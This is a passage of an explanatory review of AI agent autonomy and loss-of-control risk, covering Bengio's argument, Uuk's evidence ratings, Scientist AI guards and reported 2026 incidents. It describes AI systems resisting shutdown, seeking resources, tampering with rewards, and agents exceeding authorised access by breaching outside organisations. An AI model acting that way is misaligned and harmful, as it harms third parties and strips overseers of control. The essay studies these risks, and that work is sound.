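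Skipping the check may be sensible for the firm. If 2 per cent of unchecked jobs contain an error that costs the firm $200, the expected loss is $4 a job, less than the $10 cost of a check. But if the same error also costs customers or strangers $2,000, the total expected loss is $44 a job. The firm still saves money by not checking, although society would be better off if it did.

Chan and colleagues expect people to delegate more to agents as agents become faster, cheaper and more capable. Without a person in the process, an agent can take several consequential actions before anybody notices. An agent can also do work that its user does not understand, which is useful, but the user may then be unable to tell when something goes wrong.

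Some harm may take years to show. Chan and colleagues imagine a company asking an agent to find and hire the people who will contribute most over the long term. The agent reads applications, interviews candidates, decides whom to hire and then assesses how the new employees have done. If the agent is biased, it is also judging its own decisions, so the bias may become visible only when someone compares hiring across many companies.

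Stopping an agent can also be damaging once other systems depend on it or competitors keep theirs running. The flash crash of 2010 is an early example of how fast automated trading can go wrong. Trading algorithms reacted to one another in a destabilising loop. Those algorithms were narrow, which shows that programs acting quickly and unattended can do damage even without wide scope.

There is more evidence that human supervision has declined than that the decline has already caused much harm. The OpenAI researchers who run 16 agents at once are experts working on their own company's systems and may know which steps they can safely ignore.

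### The argument for loss of control

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) combines these mechanisms into an argument that humanity could irreversibly lose control of AI. Its 25 authors include two of the most cited researchers in the field. The paper begins by observing that companies are trying to build generalist systems that act on their own, and that progress need not stop at human ability.

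More autonomous systems might pursue goals that nobody intended. The reward used in training usually fails to capture everything the developers want, so a system may learn to pursue only what the reward literally specifies. Training also never covers every situation, so a system that behaved well in training may pursue a different goal in a new one. Somebody could also give a system a harmful goal on purpose.

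A capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to avoid correction, because it could not reach the goal if people switched it off. It could seek money, allies and influence, or copy itself to other computers, since these help with almost any goal. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. If it were skilled enough at such strategies, people might be unable to intervene.

The paper also describes how people could lose control without any resistance from the AI. Companies, governments and armed forces might have to hand over more decisions and cut back on expensive human checks, or lose to rivals that did. Eventually AI systems would fill so many important roles that people could no longer take those roles back. Uuk and colleagues call this passive loss of control, as opposed to active loss of control, in which a system works against human oversight.

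The passive version requires much weaker assumptions than the active one, since it needs only competition and work that is hard to check, not hidden goals. It would also probably be slower and more visible, which would give governments time to require human checks, as they already do in aviation and medicine. The active version could happen faster, but it depends on a disputed step from gaming a single task to resisting correction. To resist correction, a system must keep a goal across many situations and plan around the people who might interfere.

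Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) raise a similar concern from security studies in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*. They regard AI as largely beneficial in narrow domains such as chess, but worry about how widely organisations will integrate it and how much autonomy it will have. They sort the risks into misuse, accidents, "agential" risks from systems that pursue their own goals, and structural risks from the way AI changes its surroundings. An example of a structural risk is that automation in military command systems could make rival states less confident in nuclear deterrence, even if no weapon malfunctioned.

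Kilian and colleagues asked experts to rate the likelihood and impact of 47 conditions. The experts were unsure about a scenario dominated by one powerful agent and more confident about one with many interacting agents. They were also increasingly concerned about systems that fail to do what people intend or that seek influence. These opinions predate ChatGPT's popularity and cannot show which scenario is right.

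Researchers disagree about the probability of losing control of AI. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), the first in the series of reviews Bengio chairs, found that they often disagreed because they had different expectations of what society would do to limit the risk. People who agree about the technology can therefore still give very different probabilities.

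### Is the danger in the combination?

Aguirre argues that the greatest danger comes from combining high autonomy, wide generality and high intelligence (AGI), where intelligence means capability. Humans have all three, but most AI systems have had only one or two.

People can't predict a strong chess engine's moves, but they know it will only play chess. With a general-purpose system, they may not be able to foresee even what kind of task it will take on. A chatbot is general-purpose, but a person still decides whether to act on what it writes. A general-purpose agent that is autonomous but incompetent will usually fail before it does much damage.

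Systems without all three properties can still be dangerous. The 2010 trading algorithms were narrow, and so are autonomous weapons. A person can misuse a chatbot that has no autonomy. Aguirre's claim is more convincing as an account of which systems people could lose control of, because escaping control would require a system to get around many different obstacles on its own. He concludes that developers of systems with all three properties should be strictly liable for harm, and that more limited systems should receive lighter treatment.

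### What experiments say about resisting control

Uuk and colleagues looked for direct evidence of eight properties that an AI would need to escape control. They asked whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the whole property, and had results that would hold outside the experiment. Overall, they rated active loss of control "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability.

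| Property | Judgement | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | weakly plausible | most experiments prompted or strongly guided the behaviour |
| Reward hacking | weakly plausible | artificial training or prompting |
| Self-preservation | weakly plausible | invented crises in which harmful action was the obvious way out |
| Autonomous replication (copying itself without help) | speculative | two studies, with opposite results |
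| Situational awareness (using knowledge of its own position as an AI) | weakly implausible | hard to distinguish from memorised answers |

They also rated agency, persuasion and goal misgeneralisation (pursuing a wrong goal in new situations) as weakly plausible. No study scored highly on how well it applied to the real world.

In one of the more worrying experiments, Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models then tampered with their own reward, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, but further training against gaming did not remove it. The result suggests that minor gaming can lead to more serious gaming, at least after training designed to encourage it.

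Summerfield and colleagues compare this whole area of research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers collected striking anecdotes until one of them reviewed the recordings and found that trainers had been unintentionally prompting the apes' signs. One famous AI anecdote has a similar weakness. GPT-4 supposedly hired a worker online and lied to him to get past a test meant to block bots, but a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing.

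Critics also argue that researchers can make ordinary results sound frightening. Researchers may tell a model to pursue a goal at all costs and also to shut itself down, then report that it sometimes resists shutdown. A model told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better might waver in the same way, and nobody would be alarmed. This is a fair criticism of many of the experiments, but a system that controls something important could do real damage by following the wrong one of two conflicting instructions.

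Uuk and colleagues reviewed evidence on models only up to mid-2025. They point out that responsible researchers cannot let a model try to escape under fully realistic conditions, so the best evidence for the worst abilities may never exist. They also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

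Later that month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April, Anadolu Agency reported. The company disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters.

The Hugging Face attack looks like specification gaming on a large scale. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them. They pursued the score that stood in for their goal, using means nobody had authorised. The attack harmed an outside company, so critics cannot dismiss it as a toy setting with no victim, as they could the chess experiment.

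Agents built on the same model tend to respond to the same situation in the same way, so 700 of them joining an attack is less informative than 700 people independently deciding to join one. The attack does show how a fault in one model can be repeated across many agents, as Chan and colleagues had warned in 2024.

Anthropic's incidents fit the first reply to such alarms, that the tests were at fault. If a model is told to break into practice systems and reaches real ones because somebody set up the test incorrectly, it may be doing roughly what it was asked. The incidents are therefore poor evidence that models have harmful goals, but better evidence that an autonomous system can turn an ordinary human mistake into harm to strangers. Companies that use agents will make configuration mistakes too, and most know less about AI than Anthropic does.

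A second reply is that Anthropic sees a low risk from misalignment in its model, meaning the pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. This does not conflict with the incidents, because a model can cause accidents without having such goals. But the company is assessing its own product, and a low risk per model matters more as the number of agents grows. The assessment is some evidence that the model is not secretly working against people, but much weaker evidence that it will always stay within its instructions.

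These cases also happened in hacking tests, where developers had told agents to attack something, and nobody has published how many similar tests ended without trouble. They therefore cannot be used to estimate how common such behaviour is, either in those tests or among agents that book flights or edit code.

### The pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work. In August OpenAI announced that it had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that it had halted cybersecurity tests involving outside systems and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

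In September OpenAI announced a broader pause, covering other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot despite restrictions on its internet access, while the Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

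Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This counts against blaming every failure on badly configured tests, because OpenAI attributed this one to the model's behaviour and decided not to release the model as planned.

The pauses show that developers can stop when they detect a problem, which is some evidence against the idea that competition makes stopping impossible. But they were voluntary, and each company decided what to pause and when to resume. Bengio and colleagues had proposed in 2024 that governments set requirements in advance, which would take effect automatically when AI reached certain abilities and relax if progress slowed.

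### AI that answers but does not act

If autonomy is the source of these problems, developers could try to build capable systems without it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes one called Scientist AI. One part would form theories that explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions. Both would keep track of uncertainty, so an answer would be a probability that a statement is true. The system would have no goals in the world and would not try to please the person asking.

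Scientists could use such a system to compare hypotheses or choose experiments. It could also act as a guard for ordinary agents. Before an agent acted, the guard would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and software would block the action if the estimate was above a set limit.

Small risks also add up across the actions the guard allows. If the limit is one chance in 10,000 and agents carry out 100,000 actions a day just below it, about ten of them will cause serious harm each day. To stay safe, the limit has to get stricter as the number of actions grows, which will block more harmless actions. Somebody also has to define "serious harm", and an agent may find harmful actions that the definition leaves out.

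One objection is that a system that only answers questions can easily be turned into one that acts. A user can ask it which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carry that action out, report the result and ask again, and software can automate these steps. Chan and colleagues describe one such program, AutoGPT, which turned a language model into an agent by repeatedly asking it for a plan and the next step. To keep a system limited to answering questions, its owners would have to protect it from such use.

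The other main objection is economic. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that customers want work done, and that systems able to act will learn better because they can choose what to try. The spread of coding agents supports his argument. So does Bengio's own warning about competition, since a company that keeps people in charge of every action may lose to one that doesn't.

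In his alternative, which he calls Tool AI, Aguirre tries to answer this objection with law. He would allow very capable systems, including some agents, as long as people could control them and they did not combine all three of autonomy, generality and superhuman ability. Strict liability and limits on computing power would make that dangerous combination less profitable. The plan would work only if the main AI-producing countries enforced it.

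Using Scientist AI as a guard avoids much of the economic problem, because companies could keep their agents and add a check that costs far less than a human reviewer. The guard would still have to predict the effects of actions at least as well as the agent it supervised, including actions that no person had thought of.
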